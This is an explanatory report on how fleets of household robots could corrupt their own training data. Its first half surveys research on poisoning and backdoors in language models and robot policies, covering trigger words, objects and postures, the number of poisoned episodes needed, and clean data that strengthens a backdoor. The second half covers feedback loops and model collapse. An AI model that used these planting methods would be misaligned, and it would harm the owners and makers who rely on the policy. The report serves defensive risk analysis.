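The results on shares are reassuring about attempts to push a whole policy in one direction, but less so about attacks with a narrower aim. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) considers an attacker who wants to cause a mistake on one particular case and can alter a fraction η of a fixed dataset. In the worst case, the attacker can raise the probability of that mistake by an amount on the order of √η, whatever learning method the defender uses. For η = 0.01%, the square root is 1%, a hundred times the attacker's share.

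The poisoned share of the data can be a poor guide even to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that in smooth models the damage normally grows with the square of the poisoned share, so a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage. In the language models they trained, the damage instead grew as a different power of the share, and that power changed with the model's size and the length of training. In one simplified model where rare examples carry much of the information, the power can be as low as one half, so a tenth of the poison still does about a third of the damage.

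The biggest change since the early theory concerns *backdoors*, poisoned behaviours that appear only when a chosen signal, the *trigger*, is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models.

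One household in a fleet of 10,000 could easily supply more than 0.00016% of the training data, and it could record 250 episodes over a few months. A maker therefore can't rule out a backdoor just because each home supplies so little. However, an episode is very different from a document, so 250 episodes may not be enough to plant a backdoor in a robot policy.

Training on clean data also works less well against backdoors than against poisoning that shifts the model's behavior in general. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, a backdoor that made the model switch to German faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. This is probably because clean data rarely contain the trigger, so the model seldom learns to respond to it normally.

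*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

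Their explanation is that the model can't tell from the 5,000 lists alone whether the German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers. The ordinary lists involve the same task without the name or the German, so the model learns to associate German with Michael. The effect required about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. When poisoned lists were so rare that the average batch held less than one, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. The language models were also small, and the result depended on the training algorithm.

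If robot policies learn in a similar way, recordings from the rest of the fleet would supply the contrast. Suppose one household puts the same unusual mug in view during every bad episode, while thousands of other homes send recordings of the same chore without the mug. The maker could train a test policy on the suspicious household's recordings alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing those recordings with everyone else's.

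## What a hostile household could do to the shared policy

The unusual mug can work as a trigger only if the household also gets bad behaviour into the same recordings. How difficult that is depends on which parts of an episode the household controls. Four can come with owning the robot, and tampering adds a fifth:

- the scene, which includes the objects in view and their positions;
- the requests, which the robot stores as the episode's instruction;
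- the corrections, if the owner can guide the arm or steer the robot with a phone or headset;
- the outcome labels, if the maker asks the owner whether a job went well;
- the uploads, if someone breaks into the robot or its connection and alters recordings before the maker receives them.

Someone who controls the uploads can invent an episode, including actions the robot never took. Someone who controls only the other four has to get the robot to perform the bad behaviour in front of its own cameras, which is slower and leaves evidence. Most experiments on poisoning robots avoid this difficulty because the researchers wrote the poisoned episodes themselves.

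### Four attacks tested on real robot arms

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) made a robot arm abandon its task when a trigger word appeared in the instruction. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the arm's starting posture as the trigger. BackdoorVLA, an attack in *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), used an object in view combined with a phrase in the instruction. These three attacks worked only through the training data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also gave the attacker control of the training itself, which no household has.

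| Study | Poisoned training data | Trigger | Result with the trigger | Normal success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | 3 episodes beside 320 clean ones | A word | Robot failed its task in every trial | About 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 10% of 100 episodes per task | Starting posture | Robot failed its task in about 90–98% of trials | 79–97% |
| Li and colleagues | 4% | An object and a phrase | Robot completed the attacker's task in 50% of trials | 60% |
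| Huang and colleagues | 2 episodes beside 200 clean ones per task | An object | Robot completed the attacker's task in 57.5% of trials | 60% |

All three data-only attacks changed the actions in the poisoned episodes. Bühler and Schutera edited recordings, as did Guo and colleagues, so a household that copied either attack would have to tamper with its robot's uploads. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who sets the scene, the request and the recorded actions. An ordinary owner is closer to that position, because an owner who can steer the robot already influences all three. The attack would still depend on whether the maker trains on episodes that owners steer.

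Guo and colleagues envision the attacker as a maintenance technician, not an owner. The attacker must put the arm into the trigger posture each time they want the backdoor to act, and technicians routinely set a robot's joints when they calibrate it. An owner could do the same at home, but would sabotage only their own robot.

Any backdoor does nothing in other homes until its trigger appears there. A rare object or word would seldom appear in a stranger's kitchen, while a common one would also appear in thousands of training episodes in which the robot behaves normally, and those would probably teach the policy to ignore it. An attacker who wants to hurt other households therefore needs a trigger that is rare in the training data but can be brought about later by somebody. None of these studies tested a backdoor in a home that had not supplied the poisoned data.

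### Three episodes among 320

The smolVLA experiment is the most worrying for a fleet because it needed so few poisoned episodes. Bühler and Schutera trained smolVLA, a small, openly available VLA, to make an inexpensive arm pick up a blue Lego brick and put it on a black square. They trained three versions on 320 clean episodes plus zero, one or three poisoned ones, and ran each version 30 times with ordinary instructions and 90 times with the trigger word.

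With three poisoned episodes in the training data, the robot never succeeded when the instruction contained the trigger word. Instead, it moved to one fixed posture and stayed there. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, the same as the unpoisoned version, so a maker running ordinary tests would not have noticed the problem. The word also caused the failure when it appeared in the middle or at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned episodes always had it at the start.

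With one poisoned episode in its training data, the policy succeeded in 6 of 90 trials (6.7%) when the strange word appeared. The word alone lowered the unpoisoned version's success to 25 of 90 (27.8%), so the poisoned episode accounts for only the drop from 25 to 6. Some of that drop could be chance variation between training runs, because the researchers trained only one version with each number of poisoned episodes. The result for three episodes is more convincing, because the arm did exactly what the poisoned episodes had taught it instead of just missing the brick.

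The experiment used one task, one arm and one trigger word, on a bench with a plain background. Each 15-second episode contains many separate moments to learn from, so three poisoned episodes supply many poisoned training examples. Training for a long time on 323 episodes also repeats each one far more often than training on a fleet's output would.

### Disrupting a task and taking it over

A robot that freezes is usually less dangerous than one that does what an attacker wants, though a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan is an exception. Taking over a robot is much harder than making it freeze, because the policy has to keep following the attacker's plan through a whole sequence of movements.

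Huang and colleagues measured both outcomes in simulation, on four VLAs and four sets of tasks, with 1% of the training data poisoned. Their own attack completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of trials on average. It required full access to the policy's weights and a special training procedure, so the figure applies to attacks by a malicious employee or a supplier that sells the maker a finished policy, but not to attacks by a customer.

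The same study found that when earlier attacks had to rely on ordinary training, the strongest completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of trials. But these attacks made the robot fail its assigned task in 70–94% of trials, depending on the attack and the model, compared with 6–32% for unpoisoned models. When Huang and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models, they found that the robot nearly always approached the attacker's object but then often failed to carry it, release it or set it down properly. In a home, reaching for the wrong object could be enough to do damage.

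Li and colleagues had reported better results for BackdoorVLA. It completed the attacker's task in 58.4% of simulated trials on average, but in only 28% on the set with the longest tasks. On the model OpenVLA, it reached 61% when they poisoned 2% of the data and about 75% when they poisoned either 4% or 10%. Huang and colleagues' adaptation of the attack reached 10.6% on the same model with 1% of the data poisoned. The attack may become much weaker between 2% and 1%, or the adaptation may have been less effective than the original. Which explanation is right matters for a household whose share of the data is far below 1%.

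BackdoorVLA also worked better with a phrase alone as the trigger (67%) than with an object alone (46%). If that holds for other robots, a household may have more influence over the policy through what it says to its robot than through the objects it sets out.

### Controlling only the scene or the corrections

*Clean-label* poisoning changes only what the robot sees and leaves the recorded actions correct. It most closely matches a household that arranges the scene and lets the robot work normally. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested it on policies that imitate demonstrations and found them "highly vulnerable". However, when the trained policy was in use, the attack relied on the policy's uncertainty to choose critical moments for showing the trigger, and a household can't see that uncertainty.

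In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) describe a company that sells recordings that look safe but cause harm once the maker uses them to generate synthetic training data. The attacker needs full access to the model that generates the data, so this is a threat from suppliers more than from customers. They also argue that earlier attacks on imitation learning are trivial to detect by inspection, because the dangerous behaviour is visible in the recordings.

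This is only partly reassuring for a large fleet. If 10,000 homes each send 30 one-minute episodes a week, watching all 300,000 once would take 5,000 hours, or about 125 reviewers working full time. Having more people watch the recordings would also make the privacy problem worse.

Hostile corrections have received less attention. The closest experiment is in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics* (2026), which is about removing bad examples after training. In its main test, 30 of 130 demonstrations teach a consistent but wrong way of doing the task, which makes a real robot knock the object over. The researchers left out random errors that average to zero because further training on good data copes well with them. Likewise, if a household always corrected the robot in the same wrong way, the damage would be harder to undo than damage from clumsy corrections.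 But the bad demonstrations made up 23% of the data, far more than one home would normally supply.

Physical Intelligence's RECAP automatically counts every human correction as an improvement, which makes sense when trained operators supply the corrections. If owners supplied them, RECAP would also count a hostile correction as an improvement, without the check it applies to the robot's own actions.

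### Changing a language model with prompts and votes

The best evidence on outcome labels comes from chatbots, whose makers often train on users' ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary user's access, who can write prompts and vote answers up or down, while the model writes every answer.

In one test, researchers tried to get a language model with seven billion weights to present an invented animal as real. They trained it on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 10% of them from the attacker. Before training, the model picked the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had phrased the prompts. Writing the training examples directly, which an ordinary user can't do, raised the rate to 97%. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in any of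 these cases, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. At the usual doses, its answers reverted to what it had learned before the attack. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers repeated the false claim. The effect was stronger for insecure code, with 60% of the model's open-ended solutions after the attack containing a security flaw that the attacker had voted for. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace what it has learned.

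If the same is true of robots, an owner who controls only the labels could not teach a new movement, but could make an existing bad behavior more common. Suppose the robot sometimes leaves knives too close to the edge of the counter. If the owner rates those attempts as successes and the careful ones as failures, the labels consistently favor leaving knives near the edge. This is an inference from text models, and Hillel and colleagues got a far smaller effect with a second training method, so the result depends a good deal on how the maker trains the policy.

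### What a false success would do

Suppose a robot pushes a glass onto the floor while wiping a table, and the owner reports that the job went well. A system that imitates successes would be trained to copy that sweep of the arm, but a single episode among thousands would have little effect unless the system sampled it often during training.

Collective Experience Learning might amplify a false label, because it uses each failure to look for similar successes to practise. Suppose a hostile household labels an episode a success when its robot pushed a glass off a table. If another robot later makes the same mistake, the closest match could well be that episode. The policy would then practise the mistake more, making it more common, and each new failure could select the false example again.

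The method's weights allow a rough estimate. A chunk of recorded action keeps 88% of its weight at each search and gains up to 1 if the search retrieves it, so a chunk that every search retrieves in full settles at

1 / (1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3

A chunk that one search in ten retrieves averages about 0.83, so the false success could get ten times as much practice as a typical good example. The experiment did not test this because trained staff labelled the episodes in the laboratory.

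Reinforcement learning offers more protection than imitating only successes. A false success raises the critic's estimate for the movements that led to it, but honestly reported failures from other homes lower the estimate again. When a policy imitates only successes, those failures don't offset the false example. Learning While Deploying offers a level of protection between the two. It favors high critic scores, which could give a few falsely high ones disproportionate influence, though less where the scores disagree widely.

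False failures are less dangerous in systems that imitate successes, because they mainly waste good episodes. How easily someone can check a label also matters. A camera can show broken glass on the floor, but it may not show whether a plate is clean.

### Does a large fleet dilute one home?

A maker could reply that no single household matters in a fleet of thousands. Hillel and colleagues report that chatbot companies make the same assumption, treating user feedback as low-risk partly because each person's votes are diluted by everyone else's. Whether this is right depends on whether an attack needs a certain share of the data or a certain number of examples.

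In the fleet of 10,000 homes, one home supplies 0.01% of the week's episodes. If an attack needs 1% of the episodes, 100 homes would have to cooperate to supply all 3,000. If it needs a fixed number of episodes, a bigger fleet gives no extra protection. Suppose 250 episodes were enough to poison a robot policy, just as 250 documents were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. Nine homes could then supply them in a week, or one home could in about two months if the maker kept old recordings.

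Other experiments on language models support the idea of a fixed number of poisoned examples but differ on what that number is. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on a model that uses software tools. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a reliable backdoor, even when 750 would have been about half of the data, and attacks commonly succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that with 23 examples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in a smaller model. Hillel and colleagues saw the same pattern with votes. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model accepted false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34% without the poison.

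| If an attack needs | Episodes | Homes needed to supply them in one week | Time for one home alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the week's data | 3,000 | 100 | Impossible at 30 episodes a week |
| The number common in *SilentCall* | 1,000 | 34 | About 8 months |
| The number in Souly and colleagues | 250 | 9 | About 2 months |
| The number in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 23 | 1 | Less than a week |
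| The number in Bühler and Schutera | 3 | 1 | Less than a day |

Only the last row comes from a robot, and its dataset is very small. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether a fixed number of poisoned episodes would still be enough in a larger dataset. When they extrapolate, they cautiously assume that the share matters. On that assumption, poisoning about 1% of the 22,900 episodes in a public collection for the robotics software LeRobot would take roughly 230 episodes.

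Even if an attack's success depends on the household's share of the training data, other homes dilute that share least for rare chores. If the fleet records only 300 episodes of descaling a kettle in a week, and 30 of them come from one household's requests, that household supplies 10% of the examples of the task, the same share that Guo and colleagues used. The maker may also give rare chores extra weight in training because it has few recordings of them.

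### When clean data helps the attacker

Clarke and colleagues also found that clean data could strengthen a backdoor in experiments without German or lists of numbers. In one, they trained a language model on 600 examples with outdated names for birds, each addressed to Michael. When trained on these alone, the model sounded like somebody from the 19th century in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples with modern bird names and other users, the rate rose to 71.9%.

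They also tested a small image classifier, whose input is a little closer to what a robot's cameras record. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a small mark to each and labelled them all as 7. The mark then made the classifier mistake other digits for a 7 in 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked pictures of the same digits raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of different digits instead lowered it to 6.2%. In this test, clean data therefore strengthened the backdoor only when it closely resembled the poisoned data.

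Clarke and colleagues offer a simple model of why this happens. The share of the poisoned behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples and n꜀ the number of clean ones. The similarity q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The link to the task forms much more easily, so without clean data the model learns to associate the behaviour with the task instead of the trigger.

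With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 0.76. As the clean data grows without limit, the last term disappears and leaves

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ)

which depends only on the number of poisoned examples and not on their share. For 250 poisoned examples this limit is 0.14, and for 3,000 it is 0.67. In this model, a bigger fleet doing the same chores would never dilute the backdoor, but an attacker would still need enough poison to get a strong effect.

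The constants are illustrative, and nobody has fitted the model to a robot policy. It also does not explain some of Clarke and colleagues' results, such as why enough poison can work without clean data. They cite earlier experiments in which dilution did help, including one where poisoning less than about 5% of human preference data failed to create a general backdoor.

### Motives and known cases

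Poisoning the training data makes sense only as a way to affect other people's robots, since someone who wants to break their own robot can do so directly. Different attackers would have different goals.

A person with a grudge against the maker, or a dishonest competitor, might only want the robots to fail in public. The experiments suggest this is the easier goal. An extortionist could threaten to reveal a trigger that stops thousands of robots. Poisoning would be a poor way to hurt a particular person, such as a former partner, because the attacker would have to wait for a retraining round, hope the attack had worked and then get the trigger into the victim's home. Other people might try poisoning out of curiosity, as many do with chatbots.

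The cost of an attack depends on how many homes it needs. Renting nine NEO robots at $499 each would cost about $4,500 a month, and renting 100 would cost about $50,000. Attackers who rented robots would also leave names, addresses and payment details, which would make them easier to trace than an anonymous chatbot user. Hackers could avoid both problems by taking over other people's robots, as they did with Ecovacs vacuums in 2024. Poisoning a public dataset is cheaper still because it requires no robot, and Bühler and Schutera worry mainly about strangers who contribute poisoned episodes to such datasets. If a maker starts from a model trained on one of them, its policy could be poisoned before the first customer's robot arrives.

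All the robot attacks described here were experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. Bühler and Schutera give a real-world example of poisoning involving the chatbot Grok and malicious text that somebody had spread across the internet, but they give none involving a robot. Few robots do chores in homes, so attackers have had few targets, and the record so far is a poor guide to what would happen with a large fleet.

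Households could also supply false labels without meaning harm. An owner may tap "success" to dismiss the question, or report a failure because the robot was slow. A child may press whichever button makes the robot repeat something funny. These false labels are likely to be far more common than attacks, and if many owners mislabel in the same way, no single home's recordings will look suspicious.

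## How a deployed policy shapes its own training data

A fleet's recordings can skew training even if every owner is honest and every label is correct, because the current policy's behavior determines what data the next version learns from. If robots give up on stiff drawers, for example, the fleet collects no recordings of robots opening them for the next version to learn from.

The theory of such feedback loops comes from work on systems that make predictions about people, such as credit scoring and video recommendation. It gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges.

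### When retraining converges

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write θ for the numbers that define the model, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. Each retraining round fits the next model to the data that the last one produced:

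θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

The loss measures the model's error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data: when the model changes by one unit, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε units. The loss must be bowl-shaped, and γ is its minimum curvature. When γ is high, the loss rises quickly as the model moves away from the best one. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the model changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the final model by at most εβ/γ, so the model converges if this ratio is below 1.

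Suppose a robot predicts how many loads of laundry a family will want folded each week, and keeps enough time free for θ loads. With no time set aside, the family would ask for one load on average. Each load the robot has time for leads them to ask for ε more, so the mean number of requests is

1 + εθ

With squared-error loss, the best prediction is the mean, so each round of retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For this loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining converges if ε is below 1.

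| Retraining round | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Prediction, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 5.37 |
| Long run | 2 | Grows without limit |

A real family would run out of laundry, so a runaway loop ends at some limit that the formula leaves out. If people respond abruptly, the loop may also have no resting point. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than a half and 0 otherwise, so with each retraining the model's prediction switches between 0 and 1 forever.

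### Why a stable policy can be a poor one

Once retraining has converged, the model is the best fit to the data it generates, and Perdomo and colleagues call it *performatively stable*. But the maker can learn little from those data about how well a different model would do if released. In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

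If a robot folds towels well and fitted sheets badly, families may fold the sheets themselves. The recordings then contain only towels, and retraining produces much the same policy. A policy that could fold both might suit the families better, but nothing in the recordings would lead retraining to it.

The gap between a stable model and the best one is small when people react weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The best model is the one with the lowest error after people have responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to lower that error: *learning*, which means fitting what people already do, and *steering*, which means changing what people do so that the model's error falls. If owners stop giving a robot fitted sheets because it handles them badly, it fails less often, although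 it has learned nothing. The model with the lowest error may therefore not be the one a family would choose.

The convergence proof does not cover a VLA, because a neural network's loss is not bowl-shaped in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead analyses the network's predictions, because squared error is bowl-shaped in those for any network. It proves that retraining then converges to a stable set of predictions, or at least comes close to one.

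In exchange, they need a stricter assumption about the data. Similar models must produce similar data, by a measure that is finite only if the same situations can occur under both models. A home robot would violate this the first time an update enabled it to open the fridge. Their experiments also used real data that shifted according to a simulated rule, which is very different from a robot moving objects around a kitchen.

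### Stable signals

A robot may influence its own recordings too strongly for Perdomo and colleagues' condition to hold. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still converge if part of the outcome, the *stable signal*, doesn't depend on the model. In the laundry example, the stable signal is the one load the family would want folded anyway.

The method adds a penalty, δθ², for large predictions. Each round then gives

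new θ = (1 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

For positive ε, this converges whenever ε is below 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the prediction that diverged in the table settles at 1/(1.5 − 1.2), or about 3.3 loads.

That is still more than three times what the family originally wanted. Hardt claims that when a model makes many predictions and people react equally strongly to all of them, the predictions end up proportional to the stable signal, so their ranking is right even if the numbers are wrong. For example, if a click on a website depends 90% on where the site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, the ranking eventually follows quality.

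Hardt's equations also allow people to react more strongly to some predictions than to others, which can make the ranking wrong. Suppose a family would want laundry folded once a week and the floor swept 0.8 times a week, but reacts more strongly to predictions about sweeping (ε = 0.5) than about laundry (ε = 0.2). Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 1/0.8 = 1.25 for laundry and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for sweeping, so sweeping ranks above laundry.

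Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback after two rounds. In the first column of the table, the prediction rises by 1 and then by 0.5, and the ratio of the second rise to the first is ε. A maker could use this ratio to check how strongly its policy affects the data, but only if nothing else changed between rounds. A growing fleet does not meet this condition because it keeps adding new kinds of homes.

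The theorem holds even if the model changes how often each situation comes up, as long as no situation disappears. That may be the weakest assumption in homes, because a policy can stop attempting a task and owners can stop asking for it.

### Imitating only successes

Suppose a policy has two ways of picking up a mug. Gripping the handle works 90% of the time and gripping the body works 60% of the time, and the policy starts by using each equally often. The maker keeps only the successes and trains the next version to use each grip as often as it appears in them. Out of 100 attempts, 45 handle grips and 30 body grips succeed, so the next version uses the handle 60% of the time and the body 40%. Each round multiplies the odds of a handle grip by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. After ten rounds the odds are 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 to 1, or about 98% to 2%.

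Much of this is the improvement the maker wanted, since average success rises from 75% to about 89%. But some homes have mugs without handles, and the policy has almost stopped using the body grip that those mugs need. A policy that uses camera images of the mug might learn to use the body grip only in those homes, because the filter removes the failed handle grips there. That requires enough recordings from such homes and a difference that the cameras can detect, which they couldn't do with a loose handle that looks like any other.

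*On-policy self-distillation*, which trains a model on its own correct answers, shows the same effect in a toy problem. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), a model chose among 100 actions, and two groups of actions earned the same reward. The model ended up choosing only from the group it was slightly more likely to choose at the start, because that group supplied more correct answers to learn from. A penalty for departing from the original model did not prevent this, but a reinforcement learning method with the same kind of penalty kept both groups.

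How far each update can move the policy also affects whether it keeps pursuing more than one goal. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) used a toy control task with several equally good goals. One existing method immediately started going to only one of them. The paper's new method kept going to several when the researchers restricted it to small changes, but went to only one when they loosened the restriction.

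### Measured narrowing in robot policies

Studies of VLAs have found some narrowing, but they disagree about how harmful it is. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA by reinforcement learning in simulation, starting from a single demonstration, and used a video model to measure how similar its attempts were. The attempts became steadily more alike, while the success rate levelled off early. When the researchers collected 1,024 attempts per training step and kept only the more varied half, the policy learned as well as it did from all 1,024, and much better than from 512 unfiltered attempts.

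Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, looked at successful attempts separately. Reinforcement learning raised the success rates of two simulated VLAs from 41% to 75% and from 52% to 77%. Behaviour became more uniform across all attempts, as Kong and colleagues had found, but more varied among the successful ones. Much of the lost variety may therefore have been different ways of failing.

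With ordinary training, a real two-armed robot succeeded 64% of the time in unfamiliar conditions. When Li and colleagues added a reward for succeeding in unusual ways, its success rate rose to 75%.

Both studies used reinforcement learning. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) tested imitation of successes alone, on a simulated robot with two learned parts. A planner generates pictures of intermediate goals, and a controller moves the arm to reach them. The robot received up to five instructions in a row and at first completed an average of 2.69. After three rounds of training on its own successes, it completed 4.28 when each round kept all the earlier data and trained from scratch. When each round continued from the previous version and used only the newest successes, it reached 3.80 and tended to level off.

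Ten rounds of training on narrowing data evidently do not have to ruin a policy. However, Grislain and colleagues deliberately started some attempts from the positions in which earlier ones had ended, so the robot kept meeting new arrangements of objects. They also found a sign that the planner and controller were adapting to each other. After one round, the retrained controller did better with the retrained planner, but it succeeded only 87.6% of the time when given goals from human demonstrations, compared with 90.0% for the original controller.

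Other experiments suggest that performance usually plateaus. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), a policy trained for 20 rounds on its accumulated successes plus the original demonstrations, and improved little after an initial rise. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) describes a chess-playing robot policy that trained on 10,000 demonstrations and then also on 10,000 of its own attempts, 60% of them successful. The extra data made no difference beyond the noise in the tests.

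*CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a policy on its own successes has limited benefit because they mostly contain what it can already do. In simulated kitchens, such training raised the success rate on long tasks by 4.5 percentage points, from 47.4%. The gain was 11.9 points when a separate model had supplied the next step during the practice attempts, which produced successes that the policy would not have achieved alone.

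The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats collapse as the default for any model that trains on its own output, and says engineers must work against it. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds that researchers have documented robot manipulation policies getting worse between rounds, but have only inferred collapse. The second survey fits the robot experiments better. One laboratory fleet got worse when it imitated a random selection of its own successes, but most tests stop after a few rounds, whereas a home fleet could go through dozens in a year.

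### Model collapse and the value of real data

*Model collapse* is the loss of variety and accuracy in a model that repeatedly trains on its own output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a language model that trains only on text it has generated eventually produces a single outcome. Rare material disappears first. If 1% of a policy's attempts use an unusual grip and a retraining round contains 100 of its episodes, the chance that none of them shows the grip is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the next version would then have no example of it. With 10,000 episodes this would almost never happen. A large fleet therefore protects rare behaviors well in everyday chores, but less well in chores that owners seldom request, because those produce fewer episodes.

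The main reply is that makers can mix real data with a model's output. The same review reports that this is safe as long as the model's share of the data stays below a limit that depends on the task. In Hardt's simple version for language models, a fraction λ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh real data. The gap between the model and the real distribution then shrinks to λ times its previous size every round. With only 10% real data (λ = 0.9), about a tenth of the original gap remains after 22 rounds.

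Keeping all the old output slows this down. If a maker never discards anything and 10% of each new batch is real, Hardt's result implies that the gap shrinks roughly as t⁻⁰·¹, where t is the number of rounds. The gap would only halve between round 10 and round 10,000. The result assumes unlimited data in every round, so it doesn't account for the accidental loss of rare behaviour, which old recordings help to prevent.

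Suppose the original mug demonstrations, split equally between handle and body grips, make up half of the training data in every round. The share of handle grips then settles at about 59% instead of approaching 100%. The policy keeps the body grip, but its average success is about 78%, compared with the 89% it reached after ten rounds of imitating only successes. A maker that judges its policy by average success would have a reason to drop the original demonstrations.

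Robot recordings also differ from generated text in that they include real outcomes the policy didn't generate, such as whether a cup broke. This should make collapse less likely, because the outcomes add outside information in every round, provided that somebody records them correctly and the training uses the failures. They can't provide information about movements that robots no longer try.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

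Training on what a policy does can also repair the accumulating errors that come from imitating demonstrations alone. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability 0.1% at each of 100 steps and never recovers. The expected number of bad steps is then about

0.001 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) ≈ 5

because an early mistake spoils everything after it. If the policy recovered at once, the figure would be 0.1. In general, the damage grows with the square of the task's length in the first case, and only in proportion to the length in the second.

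In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the standard method for teaching a policy to recover from mistakes. The policy acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and the next version trains on these examples together with all the earlier ones. The policy still shapes its own data, but this helps because the examples come from the situations in which it needs instruction. Unlike imitating successes, DAgger lets the expert supply actions the policy would not have chosen.

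DAgger assumes that the expert can label whatever the policy encounters. In a home, the policy is corrected only when someone notices a mistake and steps in. Suppose robots drop 100 shirts and leave 100 fridge doors slightly open, and people correct 90 of the dropped shirts but only 10 of the doors. The training data then contain nine times as many corrections for shirts as for doors. If the maker also treats every uncorrected episode as a success, it will train the policy to imitate 90 episodes in which a robot left the door open.

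Corrections can be useful even when they are concentrated on a few situations. In *Mulligan* (2026), a robot policy was nearly perfect from most starting positions, and a small group of positions accounted for almost all its failures. The method therefore starts some of each round's practice attempts from the exact positions where the policy has just failed, while others start from new positions. The researchers found those failures by testing the policy from a fresh set of positions in every round, since, as *Mulligan* notes, a position's difficulty is visible only after the policy has tried it.

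A family is unlikely to test its robot systematically, and people may pay less attention as the robot improves. If owners book remote operators only for chores they already consider difficult, the operators will also miss most of the subtle mistakes the robot makes in easy ones.

### Owners who work around the robot

Owners can change the data by asking less often for chores their robots do badly. Suppose the robots in a fleet fold shirts successfully 90% of the time and fitted sheets 40% of the time, and owners initially ask for equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 65%. After several failures, owners ask for sheets only one time in ten, and the rate rises to 85% without any change to the policy. The robots now record far fewer attempts at folding sheets, the chore they most need to practice.

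People may also rearrange their homes to suit the robot. They might leave cupboard doors ajar, put away a rug that catches the wheels or buy cups the robot grips well, much as people pick up cables before starting a robot vacuum. A policy trained on recordings from these homes gets less practice with rugs and closed cupboards, which the robot will still encounter in a new customer's home.

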